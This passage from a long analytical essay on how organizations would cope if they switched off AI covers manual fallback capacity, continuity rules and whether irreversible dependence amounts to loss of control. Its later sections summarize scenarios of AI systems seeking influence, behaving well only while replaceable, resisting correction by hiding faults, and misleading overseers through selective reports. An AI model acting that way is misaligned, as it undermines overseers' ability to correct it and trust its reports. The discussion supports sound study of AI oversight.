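| Irish hospitals | 31 of 54 canceled some services | Same day | Up to 4 months | Delayed treatment; total unknown | Patients and taxpayers |
| US ground stop | No normal departures | None attempted | 5 hours | Delays | Airlines and passengers |
| AccComp | Reports continued, with errors | At once | Permanent; skills still recovering after about 2 years | Financial errors | AccComp and its clients |

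The percentages measure different things, so the table cannot rank the organizations. But Hydro and Maersk may have kept so much more than NATS's 7.5% because their computers sent instructions to people and machines, and staff could pass on much of the same information by phone or on paper. The NATS computer processed the flight plans itself, at 800 an hour. An AI that settles a million insurance claims a day is much more like the NATS system than like Maersk's booking software, so 80% would be a very optimistic target for the insurer.

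### Why an AI-run organization could do worse

Nearly all of these organizations had once done the work by hand, so they are not a fair sample of those that might one day have to switch off an AI. NATS's flight planning was mostly manual until 2004. Hydro had its retired workers, and many Irish doctors had never stopped using paper charts. A company that has always been run by AI would never have had staff with this knowledge, and other companies lose it as people leave. The panel in the NATS case warned that by 2030 the company would effectively have nobody left who could maintain its existing flight-data systems, because the staff who understood them would have retired.

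Most of them also expected their systems back soon, so it made sense to postpone work and ask staff for overtime. Hydro could draw on stock, and airlines could put stranded passengers in hotels. None of these measures works indefinitely. NATS sensibly did not try to recruit and train dozens of typists that morning, so its outage provides no evidence about how quickly an organization could build a manual service. Only AccComp, of the six, had to manage permanently without its old system, and it needed outside help with a task that a small team had once done itself.

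There is little evidence from AI systems that organizations have withdrawn. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that removing an AI system does not restore the human skills it displaced, but has little direct evidence. One of Frimpong's examples is an experimental tool that Amazon built to score job applicants and abandoned after finding it was biased against women. Reporters explained why Amazon dropped the tool, but no independent account describes how its recruiters worked afterward. The recruiters had also never relied on the tool alone, so even a full account would reveal little about an organization whose AI had been making the decisions.

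The evidence may also be biased in the other direction, because investigators study failures that strand hundreds of thousands of people and rarely write about companies that lose their software and cope. Even so, an organization that had switched off its AI because it no longer trusted it could not plan on working by hand only until the system came back.

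## Continuity plans and the choice of a smaller human-run core

An organization that can do only a few percent of its work by hand has to choose which work to keep. Governments and banks already make this choice in continuity plans, which describe how they will keep operating through a fire, a flood or a cyberattack. The same methods can help identify the essential core of an AI-run operation.

### How US agencies decide what must continue

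US federal agencies follow the *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), issued by FEMA, the agency that coordinates disaster response. The directive starts from eight national essential functions, which include defending the country, stabilizing the economy and providing for people's health and safety. Each agency lists the work that the law gives it and classes as nonessential anything that can wait until the emergency is over. For essential work, it sets a maximum tolerable downtime, the longest interruption it can accept before its mission suffers serious damage. Essential work that directly carries out the agency's mission is called a mission essential function. For FEMA, one such function is leading recovery after a disaster. If a mission essential function has to run without a break to support one of the eight national functions, the agency can propose it for a higher category, and a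 board drawn from several agencies reviews the proposal.

The agency then does a business process analysis to work out what each function needs. Planners write down what the function produces, who does it, and which equipment, records, buildings and outside suppliers it depends on. The entries are specific, such as the directive's example of four licensed civil engineers with secret clearance needed at a backup site within eight hours.

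To decide which weaknesses to fix first, planners score each threat from 1 to 5 on three scales and multiply the scores:

*risk = likelihood × vulnerability × impact*

Suppose a benefits agency rates an AI outage 3 for likelihood and 5 for both vulnerability and impact, because nobody could do the work without the AI. Multiplying these scores gives a risk of 75 out of a possible 125. Training enough staff to lower vulnerability to 2 would cut the risk to 30. The scores are only judgments, and FEMA encourages agencies to adapt the formula.

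After a disruption, agencies must resume their essential functions within 12 hours of activating the plan and sustain them for at least 30 days, or until normal operations return. The functions do not have to run in full, and planners record whether each one could produce less, or something different, without failing. For example, the benefits agency might pay everyone last month's amount instead of recalculating it.

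The directive offers four main ways to protect a function: spread it over several sites, hand it to staff elsewhere, move its usual staff, or strengthen the existing site. These protect better against losing a building than against losing a method of work, because a second site that uses the same AI has the same faults.

A companion FEMA directive makes one senior official, the "mission owner", accountable for each essential function. A circular that FEMA updated the same month offers the same approach as guidance for companies and local governments. The federal system may change, because the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) called the system's categories of functions "overlapping and overbroad" and ordered a review of continuity policy within 180 days. No replacement seems to have appeared, so the 2024 directives are apparently still in force.

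### What financial regulators allow

British financial regulators ask firms to begin with the services that outsiders rely on. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2021), a joint policy paper, set out the current approach, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2022) explains it for banks and insurers. An important business service is one whose disruption could cause customers intolerable harm or threaten the firm or the financial system. For each one, the firm sets an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption it considers tolerable and always includes a time limit. The firm maps the people, systems and suppliers behind the service and tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in such scenarios since March 2025.

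An impact tolerance applies to the service, not the software that delivers it, so a firm may use a different method or deliver less for a while. The insurer with 400 adjusters could promise an answer within 24 hours to anyone waiting for urgent treatment and within 30 days to everyone else. Without the AI, its staff might be able to meet the 24-hour limit but not the 30-day one.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. When an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have an exit strategy that lets it leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming the quality of its service to clients. It also needs a tested plan for moving the work and data to another supplier or in-house. Contracts for these services must include a transition period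 in which the old supplier keeps working.

The exit rules therefore leave a firm little room to reduce service during a planned departure. DORA's continuity rules are more flexible about sudden failures, because they give priority to critical or important functions and let a firm restore the rest later. A transition period would not help in a case like the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, which gave customers only a few hours. A bank could also satisfy the exit rules by switching AI suppliers, without anyone learning to do the work.

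### Three proposals for AI

A time limit on outages can miss an AI failure. In *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), the Oxford researcher Shelby gives the example of a bank whose credit model becomes less accurate as the bank takes on a new kind of customer. The model still scores every application on time, so the service never goes down and never exceeds its impact tolerance. Shelby wants firms to decide in advance how many wrong answers count as a failure and to monitor for them.

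Shelby's AI Resilience Framework is meant to fit AI into the continuity rules that financial firms already follow. A firm first lists the AI systems behind each important service, then classifies each system by how much the service depends on it and what could replace it. A system is *substitutable* if another model could take over, *degradable* if people or ordinary software could provide a reduced service within the impact tolerance, and *irreducible* if there is no workable fallback. The firm also checks how many of its services rely on the same supplier.

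Shelby's most important claim is that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". People count as a fallback only if the firm employs enough of them, they can still do the work without AI, and they practice it. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm's AI assistant answers customers' questions, and a staffed contact center could take over. This works until managers cut the center's staff because they have so little to do. In another example, a firm replaces the fixed rules that monitored its payments with a machine-learning model and scraps the rules. The model is then irreducible. The firm could have avoided this by keeping the old rules up to date.

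The claim fits the experience of AccComp, the accounting firm that trained one expert and found that one was not enough. But Shelby's examples are invented, and the framework has no numerical thresholds, so two firms could classify the same AI system differently.

Under the duty that Perez proposes, hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum level of service during an AI interruption, and the public could hold them to it. They might need enough capacity to triage patients, authorize payments or keep water flowing, with the level set by rules for each sector. Organizations would keep offline copies of essential records that the AI could not alter, and test whether they could restore them. The regulator would need a similar plan, so that it could order an AI to stop without depending on that AI for its own work.

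Some people who work on AI safety have suggested a simpler test, which is whether an institution could run under stress for 72 hours this week without AI. For a chemical plant, this would mean agreeing on which warning signs require staff to switch the AI off, naming the operators who may do it, and setting a time limit (perhaps 30 minutes) for bringing the plant under stable manual control. Managers would track how many staff had taken part in drills. Once repaired, the AI would at first only give advice while people ran the plant.

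All three are proposals, and no trials of them seem to have been published. Their main advantage over a general promise to fall back on human staff is that an inspector could check whether an organization had carried them out.

### A million claims and 400 people

The insurer's example shows how much a small core can do. Its adjusters normally settle 20 claims a day each, or one every 24 minutes. In an emergency they could leave the exact payment for later and decide only whether to authorize the treatment. If that takes ten minutes, each person can decide 48 claims in an eight-hour day:

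400 × 48 = 19,200 claims, or 1.9% of the million that arrive

If 1% of claims are urgent, the staff can decide all 10,000 of them in a little over half the day. If 3% are urgent, 10,800 people who need an answer on the first day will not get one.

Someone also has to find the urgent claims, which the AI used to do. If a person needs 30 seconds per claim, sorting a million takes 8,333 hours, or a full day's work for more than 1,000 people. The insurer has 400 people, so it needs a sorting method that works without the AI and without people reading every claim.

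A simple program could flag claims by treatment code, picking out treatments such as emergency surgery and cancer drugs. Suppose it flags 90% of the urgent claims and, by mistake, 2% of the others. Staff would then have 9,000 urgent claims and 19,800 false alarms to check. At a minute each, this would take 60 people all day. The remaining 340 could decide 16,320 claims. That is enough to cover the 9,000 urgent claims flagged, plus the 1,000 the program missed if those patients or their doctors phone to complain.

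So the core works on the first day, but it leaves about 984,000 claims waiting, and some of them will become urgent. A patient who could wait a week for a scan may be in danger after three weeks. The table assumes that one in every 1,000 waiting claims becomes urgent each day.

| Day | Claims waiting that morning | Urgent claims to decide that day | Claims staff can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 16,320 |
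| 4 | 3.0 million | 13,000 | 16,320 |
| 8 | 6.9 million | 16,900 | 16,320 |
| 30 | 28.5 million | 38,500 | 16,320 |

From the eighth day, the staff cannot keep up with even the urgent claims. In Shelby's terms, the AI is degradable for a week and irreducible after that. The insurer would pass a 72-hour test but miss the 30-day target that FEMA sets for federal agencies.

Even a week is optimistic, because it requires all 400 people to work every day. If they took two days off a week, an average of 286 would be at work. With 60 of them sorting claims, the other 226 could decide 10,848, and the core would be too small by the second day.

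The insurer could gain time by slowing the growth of the backlog. Suppose ordinary software paid every claim under $200, and these made up 70% of claims but included none of the urgent ones. The backlog would then grow by about 284,000 a day instead of 984,000, and with all 400 people at work, the core would last about three weeks.

The backlog would also outlast the emergency. Without the rule for small claims, 29.5 million claims would be waiting after 30 days. If the repaired AI settled 1.1 million claims a day while a million new ones arrived, clearing the backlog would take almost ten months. If the insurer had switched the AI off for good, it would never settle the claims it had put off as nonessential.

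### What a small core needs

The insurer's core depends on staff being able to decide one claim without deciding the others. They can authorize a heart operation without knowing what happened to a claim for new glasses. They also need records they can read. If the AI kept each patient's history only as notes for its own use, ten minutes per claim would be far too little time, even with a perfect offline copy.

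The sorting program, the payment software and the telephones must also work when the AI is off. An insurer could easily overlook the telephones. If the AI normally answers them, the 1,000 patients whose urgent claims the sorting program missed will have no way to reach a person.

The 400 people need to know the work and to have practiced deciding, without a recommendation on the screen, whether a treatment is necessary. They also need permission to leave most of the work undone. If the law gives the insurer 30 days to answer every claim, its managers may spread the staff across all the claims to show that they are trying to comply. A regulator could prevent this by agreeing beforehand to suspend the deadline for less urgent claims.

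Some organizations have much less freedom to refuse demand. An American hospital with an emergency department must by law examine anyone who comes in asking for treatment, so its core has to include enough doctors to examine them all.

### Services with no small core

A bank that wanted to process only the most important 2% of its payments by hand might have to process most of the others too, because one payment can depend on many earlier ones. Before staff can let a customer pay for surgery, for example, they need to know whether the account holds enough money. That depends on whether the customer's salary has arrived, which depends on the employer's account, which depends on payments from the employer's own customers.

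The sociologist Charles Perrow called systems like this *tightly coupled* because their parts depend closely on one another, with little slack. He argued that accidents are normal in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling also makes it hard to keep the essential core small. An emergency operation needs a surgeon, but also blood, sterile instruments, a working laboratory and someone to move the patient. FEMA has agencies list such support separately, and a hospital that did the same might find that its core included much of the hospital.

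Designers can sometimes create a small core by adding slack. When a bank's computers are down, a card network can approve purchases on the bank's behalf up to a preset limit, without checking the latest balance. Some customers will spend money they do not have, and the bank accepts that loss so that everyone else can buy food. Stored water, spare blood and a few days' stock in a warehouse also provide slack. But an organization has to pay for it before the AI fails, and efficiency drives tend to remove it.

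### The people left waiting

A small core moves the harm onto the people refused service, and calling their claims nonessential can hide this. The insurer's plan leaves more than 980,000 people without an answer on the first day. The sorting program works best for patients whose doctors use the right codes, and the telephone line works best for people who speak the language well and can spend an hour on hold. The 1,000 urgent claims the program misses each day may therefore belong mostly to patients who already have trouble getting care.

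But the insurer has to choose which claims to decide first. If it took them in random order, its 400 people would decide 19,200 on the first day, and only about 192 would be urgent. With the sorting program, they can decide at least 9,000 urgent claims. Triage does less harm, provided the insurer looks for the people the program misses and keeps moving claims up as they become urgent. The insurer could also publish its priorities in advance, so that patients and doctors can object to them before an emergency, and compensate people for the costs of delay.

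The objection is much stronger against an organization that could have afforded a larger core. If the insurer cut its claims office from 2,000 people to 400 and kept the savings, its customers would suffer most of the harm when the AI stopped. A legal minimum like the one Perez proposes would limit such cuts.

### When the core exists only on paper

An untested human-run core can be worse than none, because it gives managers a reason to hand more work to the AI. The plan may also count the same people more than once. If an insurer uses one supplier's AI to settle claims, answer the telephones and check for fraud, all three services will stop when that AI fails, and the same 400 people cannot cover them all.

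A drill would reveal many of these problems at little risk to customers. For three days every few months, the insurer could have its staff sort and decide urgent claims without the AI, while the AI went on serving customers. Comparing the two sets of decisions would show which urgent claims the sorting program had missed and how long the work took. If each claim took 15 minutes instead of ten, the 340 people left after sorting could decide only 10,880 a day, barely enough for the first day.

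This kind of drill would not show how customers behave when they are actually waiting. If 1% of the 980,000 people without an answer phoned each day, and each call took five minutes, the calls would occupy 102 of the 400 staff. The insurer could test how its staff cope by adding simulated calls to the drill, or it could set up a recorded message for most callers and keep a separate line for doctors.

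## Whether dependence that cannot be undone is a loss of control

By its eighth day without AI, the insurer could no longer decide even its urgent claims. If every insurer, hospital and water company were in that position, a government could still order their AI systems off, but it would badly hurt its own citizens. On one view, such a country has already lost control of AI, however well the systems behave. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

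1. People control a system only if they can withdraw from it in practice.
2. People cannot in practice withdraw from a system that keeps them alive or keeps order, once nothing else can do its job.
3. Therefore, people who depend irreversibly on such a system have lost control of it, even if it does everything they want.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but each is too simple as it stands.

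### How control could slip away

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a world in which companies and governments train AI to pursue things that are easy to measure. A police force that wants fewer reported crimes, for example, can prevent crime or discourage people from reporting it. At first people notice such problems and improve the measures. As the economy becomes more complicated, they need AI to do this too, and that AI also pursues something measurable. People get richer throughout, so there may never be a moment when most of them agree that something has gone wrong.

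The second half of the essay is about AI systems that seek influence. While people can still replace such a system, it does best by being useful and looking harmless. Once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, the system has much less to gain by cooperating. If Christiano is right, depending irreversibly on a well-behaved system may remove its reason to behave well.

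*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with one another. Countries with loose rules attract these companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. In one version, citizens ask their governments to shut the companies down and go back to production run by people. The governments find no way to do this short of civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive. Shutting down a single company would achieve little, because competition would push others to replace it.

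Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence even if no AI system seeks power. People now influence governments and companies by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because governments and companies need their work. In August 1991, a Soviet coup collapsed after members of a special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, an order that robots might have obeyed. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-run economy to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. People might still grow richer for a time while controlling a shrinking share of resources.

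These arguments about the future leave gaps. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for omitting mechanisms and assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. Carl Shulman, in the comments on *What failure looks like*, doubted that a partial loss of control would last. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to undo most of the damage, while people who could no longer undo it would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. If he is right, it matters a great deal whether people can still reverse course when they notice the problem.

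### Controlling something without being able to leave it

People can control something they cannot give up, as long as they can correct what it does. A pilot at 35,000 feet cannot stop flying, but she controls the plane because she can steer it. A patient may be unable to live without a pacemaker, but his doctor can reprogram it.

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, argues that citizens who leave lawmaking to representatives keep some control because they can criticize, organize against and replace them. Yao assumes an AI that carries out every task flawlessly, and argues that people would still have to decide what it was for and revise arrangements that had become harmful. Yao links revision to refusal because refusing helps only if people can do something afterward. Opting out is not a meaningful refusal if it leaves someone with long delays or worse service.

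The first premise should therefore require that people can in practice correct the system or withdraw from it. An AI system could meet that requirement if people could reliably change its goals, even if nobody could do its work.

But people may be unable to correct a system when they most need to. Unlike an aircraft, a capable AI agent might resist correction by hiding a fault or working around a new instruction. People would then have to stop it, and they would be reluctant to do so if they could not manage without it. The claim that irreversible dependence is a loss of control is too strong for ordinary machines but close to right for a system that might resist correction.

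### One system or all of them, now or ever

Whether people can withdraw in practice depends partly on whether they are withdrawing from one AI system or from AI in general. The Pentagon planned to replace Claude with models from other companies, which would let it leave one supplier without giving up AI. Premise 2 applies to a single AI system only if no other system could do its work, and to AI in general only if people and ordinary software could not do the work either.

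The answer also depends on how long people have to regain control. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Dependence alone does not meet that standard, and neither does failing to regain influence by a particular date.

The insurer could stop using AI over ten years by training adjusters while the system kept settling claims. This would work if the AI were merely expensive or disappointing. But if the insurer thought the AI was deceiving it, it could not safely keep the system running that long. An organization can therefore lose its ability to stop using an AI system when it stops trusting that system.

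### Electricity, farming and sewers

The strongest reply to the argument is that people already depend irreversibly on many things without having lost control to them. The world probably had no more than about ten million people before farming and now has more than eight billion, nearly all of whom would starve if farming ended. Large cities would soon have epidemics without sewers. Americans also accepted machine telephone switching, with no practical way to return to human operators.

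The sewer example shows that irreversible dependence is not always a loss of control, but it may not apply to AI, which may differ from a sewer in at least four ways. An army is a useful comparison because a country may depend on its army for survival and can also lose control of it.

| | Sewer | Army | Advanced AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes important decisions | No | Yes | Yes |
| May pursue aims of its own | No | Yes | Possibly |
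| Can influence its overseers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hard to replace | Yes | Yes | Depends on the alternatives |

People can let a system make decisions without losing control. A program that pays every claim under $200 makes thousands of decisions a day, but the insurer can predict all of them. Courts make decisions that nobody can predict, and citizens accept this partly because judges give reasons and higher courts can overrule them.

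An AI system's aims matter more, because a system pursuing a goal its owners had not chosen might behave well during inspections and differently afterward, whereas a sewer can only break. How often this will happen is uncertain, and Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems.

A system can also influence its overseers without being unusually persuasive. If the insurer's managers learn about claims only from the AI's reports, the AI can mislead them by leaving something out. Independent records and a few skilled auditors would help, which is another reason to keep people who understand the work.

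An AI system could be easier to replace than a sewer, since a company can sometimes switch models in an afternoon while a city needs decades to rebuild its pipes. But switching will not help if the new model has the same fault or if hundreds of other systems rely on the old one. An AI system that differed from a sewer only in having its own aims, or only in controlling what its overseers knew, might be manageable. One that differed in both ways and had no replacement would be much closer to an army that no longer took orders.

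### Control through ordinary institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a more optimistic view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power to change the world around it. They accept that capability will probably keep growing and want institutions to keep it from becoming dangerous power.

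Most of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor propose are already familiar from other fields. Auditors can test a system before and during use, and monitoring can alert a person to step in when the system departs from expected behavior. Designers can give it access only to what each task requires, add circuit breakers and make its actions reversible. The insurer could hold large payments for a day so that staff could cancel them. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want people to approve every action, because reviewers would end up approving actions without checking them, or the company would lose to a less careful rival. They expect more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

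These methods give people ways to correct a system they cannot do without. They work less well if AI becomes much more capable than its supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that this would not happen where people also had AI to help them, but they acknowledged that an arms race could weaken the usual incentives for safety. At Anthropic, human reviewers see only a tiny fraction of what the company's agents do. Such a company may still have good control, but that control depends heavily on the software that selects which transcripts people see.

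*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects do not show that AI will keep resembling earlier technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, defends resilience as an alternative to extraordinary measures such as restricting what companies may release. It also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance is a serious problem for their approach, because somebody has to pay for audits and fallbacks before an emergency.

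### Living under a power that behaves well

The hardest part of the argument to accept is that people can lose control of a system that does everything they want. Republican philosophers (named for the Roman republic, not the American party) have a reason to take it seriously, because they think a person is unfree when someone else could interfere in her choices at will, even if he never does. They call this domination. For example, a slave with a kind master may spend the day as he likes, but only because the master allows it.

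*Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the idea to AI, quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit's requirement that there be "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little or no consequence to himself. Interference does not always involve domination. If a recovering alcoholic asks a friend to lock up the drinks, the friend interferes with his choices but does not dominate him, because the alcoholic set the terms and can change them.

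The idea applies to the owners of AI systems. A supplier that could raise its prices tenfold or withdraw its model has power over a hospital that cannot switch, even if it treats the hospital well. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) similarly describes domination through AI as one person or group using AI to make others serve its goals. Regulators and courts can limit a supplier's power without making its customers less dependent, as they can with an electricity company.

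The idea is harder to apply to an AI system itself. Pettit describes interference as more or less intentional, so a flood cannot dominate a town. To dominate people, an AI system would need to be able to worsen their choices, do so more or less intentionally, and be free of their effective control. It would not need to be conscious, since a company can dominate its workers without having feelings. An agent that plans around people's reactions may act intentionally enough, although philosophers could reasonably disagree. As long as the owner can reliably retrain or stop the system, the owner is usually the one who dominates. If the owner lost that power too, the system could dominate both the owner and the customers.

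Some philosophers, including Ian Carter, think freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, a supplier with a one-in-a-million chance of cutting off a hospital takes away hardly any freedom. This seems reasonable when the chance is well known and stable. But nobody can estimate the chance that precisely for an AI system that has only recently taken over a hospital, so both views favor keeping some independent check on it. Domination can be wrong without being a catastrophe, and some people might accept a little of it in return for much better medical care.

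### Paying to keep an option open

Economists have a separate reason for caution about irreversible choices. In a 1974 paper on environmental preservation, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the benefits were uncertain and development was permanent. If people may learn more later, preserving the area has extra value because it lets them act on what they learn. This is true even for someone who cares only about average outcomes and not about risk.

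Suppose the insurer has started using AI and must decide whether to close its old claims operation, which it could not later reopen. Keeping the operation usable for another year would cost $30 million. There is a 10% chance that the AI has a serious fault, and by the end of that year the insurer will know whether it does.

| Decision now | Later result if AI is sound (90%) | Later result if AI is faulty (10%) | Average |
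|---|---|---|---|
| Close the old operation | +$100 million | −$500 million | +$40 million |
| Keep it for a year | +$100 million | −$100 million | +$80 million |

Closing the old operation produces an average gain of $40 million. Keeping it for a year raises that average by $40 million, to $80 million, or $50 million after the $30 million cost, so the insurer should keep it. If the chance of a fault were below 7.5%, keeping the operation would be worth less than it cost.

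The option is worth nothing if the insurer would not discover the fault in time or would not act on it. AccComp learned about its accounting errors months later, from outsiders, so a year might be too short in a similar case. The insurer may also decide badly if other people bear the losses. If $400 million of the damage from closing the old operation fell on patients, the insurer would lose $100 million either way and would have no financial reason to keep the old operation.

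*Radical Optionality*, a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI, applies similar reasoning to governments. It says there is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, but great uncertainty about how, so governments should keep a broad range of responses available. But delay can also do irreversible harm. If a hospital waits five years to use a better diagnostic system, some of its patients may die in the meantime. The insurer's example involves no such delay, because the company already uses the AI and pays only to keep an alternative.

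### The enrichment paradox

Park and colleagues, who estimated how much practice people need to stay skilled, have also tried to calculate when dependence becomes irreversible. In their equation for human skill (*H*), people learn from the work they still do and forget as they delegate more. A second equation covers the share of work they delegate, which depends partly on the AI's capability (*K*), a fixed number:

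*change in delegation = response to the gap between AI and human ability + social pressure to delegate*

Together, the equations form a feedback loop. When people delegate more, their skill falls, which makes AI look better by comparison and encourages them to delegate still more.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps at different levels of AI capability. Skill fell sharply around a threshold of 0.85:

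| AI capability (*K*) | Human skill (*H*) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

They call this the enrichment paradox, after an ecological model in which a richer food supply can destabilize predator and prey populations. When they changed the assumptions one at a time, the threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92.

To connect the model to real people, they estimated how fast skill fades in four cases:

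| Case | Decline | Period | Estimated forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students using GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Endoscopists using AI | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.02 per week |
| Spatial memory of GPS users | About 30% | 3 years | 0.01 per month |
| Airline pilots | 38% | About 20 years | 0.002 per month |

These fits are very weak evidence for the model. Each forgetting rate comes from a single decline, using the formula:

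*forgetting rate = −ln(1 − decline) ÷ time*

For the endoscopists, the formula gives a rate of −ln(0.79) ÷ 12, or about 0.02. A decline of 5% or 50% would also have produced a rate, so the fit could not have failed. The formula also describes skill that fades smoothly, with no threshold.

A larger test used mathematics scores from PISA, an international exam for 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model accounted for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores with three estimated parameters. Two simpler kinds of curve fitted slightly better but needed 16 and 30 parameters, so Park and colleagues preferred their own model. However, they measured delegation by internet access, and countries with more internet access may differ in many other ways. The researchers accept that they cannot tell from this comparison what caused the scores to fall.

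The PISA test also cannot support the threshold, because AI capability appears only in the equation for delegation, and the researchers replaced that equation with figures for internet access. Without the simulation's random variation, the model's fully skilled state remains stable until AI capability reaches 1. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis and propose testing it by tracking people's skill over time and checking whether that skill recovers after AI is removed.

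Their claim about irreversibility depends heavily on how fast people learn. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. But suppose people start with no skill, stop using AI completely and learn at rate *α*. With the researchers' usual assumption about beginners, the skill equation gives:

*time to regain half of full skill = about 4.6/α*

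At the learning rate estimated from PISA, 0.013 (apparently per year), this takes about 350 years, while at a rate of 1 per year it takes less than five. But national exam scores are a poor guide to how quickly motivated adults can relearn a job, and AccComp's accountants were clearly improving within about two years. Park and colleagues found that recovery took 28 time units when beginners had a good base to learn from and 78 when they had almost none, so they recommend preserving training programs, documentation and apprenticeships.

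## Human control of goals instead of operations

On one view of AI, people don't need to be able to do a system's work, as long as they can set its aims and limits and replace it if it doesn't follow them. A city council has this kind of control over sewers. It cannot lay a pipe, but it decides where the sewer goes and can hire another contractor if the first one does bad work. If such control is enough, people would never have to do the job again, and how long they took to relearn it would matter much less.

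Human control of goals suits AI-run operations because setting a goal takes about as much effort for a million decisions as for a thousand. But people can easily believe they control a system this way when they don't, so the idea needs a test.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in a situation and to the facts that bear on them. It meets the tracing condition if at least one person who designs or uses it understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

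Tracking depends on what a system would do if the reasons or the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did this very well, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A good record is therefore weak evidence of tracking unless it includes cases where the right and wrong reasons lead to different answers.

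Tracing fails when no one person has both the knowledge and the responsibility it requires, regardless of formal roles. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will use it sensibly, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

Neither condition requires that anyone be able to do the system's work or be present when it acts. Meeting both doesn't guarantee good behavior either. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack controls it, which is why the commander is to blame.

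### A logistics firm with 50 office staff

Suppose an AI runs a logistics firm that makes 200,000 deliveries a day. It accepts orders, assigns them to trucks and tells the drivers where to go. The 50 people in the office have told it to put medical supplies first and never to let a driver work more than ten hours.

The firm can test tracking in a simulation by lowering a poor clinic's payment and checking whether its insulin arrives later. This could reveal that the AI has been delivering medicine early only because hospitals pay more, a flaw that would otherwise stay hidden until such a clinic ordered insulin. For tracing, the operations director, and not only the supplier, would need to know the AI's weaknesses, such as planning badly in heavy snow, and accept that she is answerable if she leaves it in charge during a blizzard.

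Some human reasons are much closer to a system's actions than others. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange them on a scale from immediate (proximal) to distant (distal). At the logistics firm, the scale might look like this:

| Reason | Example | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate intention | Send this truck by the northern road | A dispatcher |
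| Plan | Deliver all medical supplies by noon | The operations director |
| Rule | No driver works more than ten hours | Managers or lawmakers |
| Value | Do not risk lives to save money | Society |

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on "autopilot" hit a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognize. The car would have responded to its driver's immediate intentions, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it did not respond to his more distant aim of arriving alive, since it did not slow down and pull over when he failed to react to its warnings.

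At the logistics firm, by contrast, nobody gives the AI immediate instructions any more, so people can control it only through plans, rules and values. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn that a looser idea of control, common in engineering, could count people as in control when they are "holding very loose reins" and do not understand how the system carries out their general plans. An instruction to make the trucks profitable would be an example of this very loose control.

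Distant reasons also leave many choices open. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that the relevant reasons may not favor any one option. If two clinics need the last refrigerated truck equally, no human reason settles which one the AI picks. One such choice hardly matters, but a system that makes thousands could favor the same town every time unless the managers told it to alternate. Kozlovski also notes that the tracing condition is deliberately vague about how well someone must understand a system. The operations director could learn how the AI usually behaves, but if the condition required understanding its inner workings, probably nobody could meet it for today's most advanced models.

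Philosophers also disagree about what tracking shows. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* describes an objection that tracking confuses people's motives with facts that count in favor of an action. A weak bridge is a reason for anyone to send a truck another way. If the AI avoids the bridge, it has responded to a good reason, but this does not show that the managers control it or are responsible for the choice. A better test would be for the managers to change a priority that is theirs to set and see whether the AI follows the new one.

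### From weapons policy to Shenzhen

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the British campaign group Article 36 was using it by 2013. Campaigners worried that a person could technically take part in an attack by pressing a button whenever a light came on, without the information to make a real decision. Some scholars concluded that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others thought it was enough for commanders to follow proper targeting procedures and use the weapon only where it would behave as intended.

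Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the second approach could work in principle but doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to know how accurate the weapon was, whether it could comply with the laws of war where it was used, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off in time.

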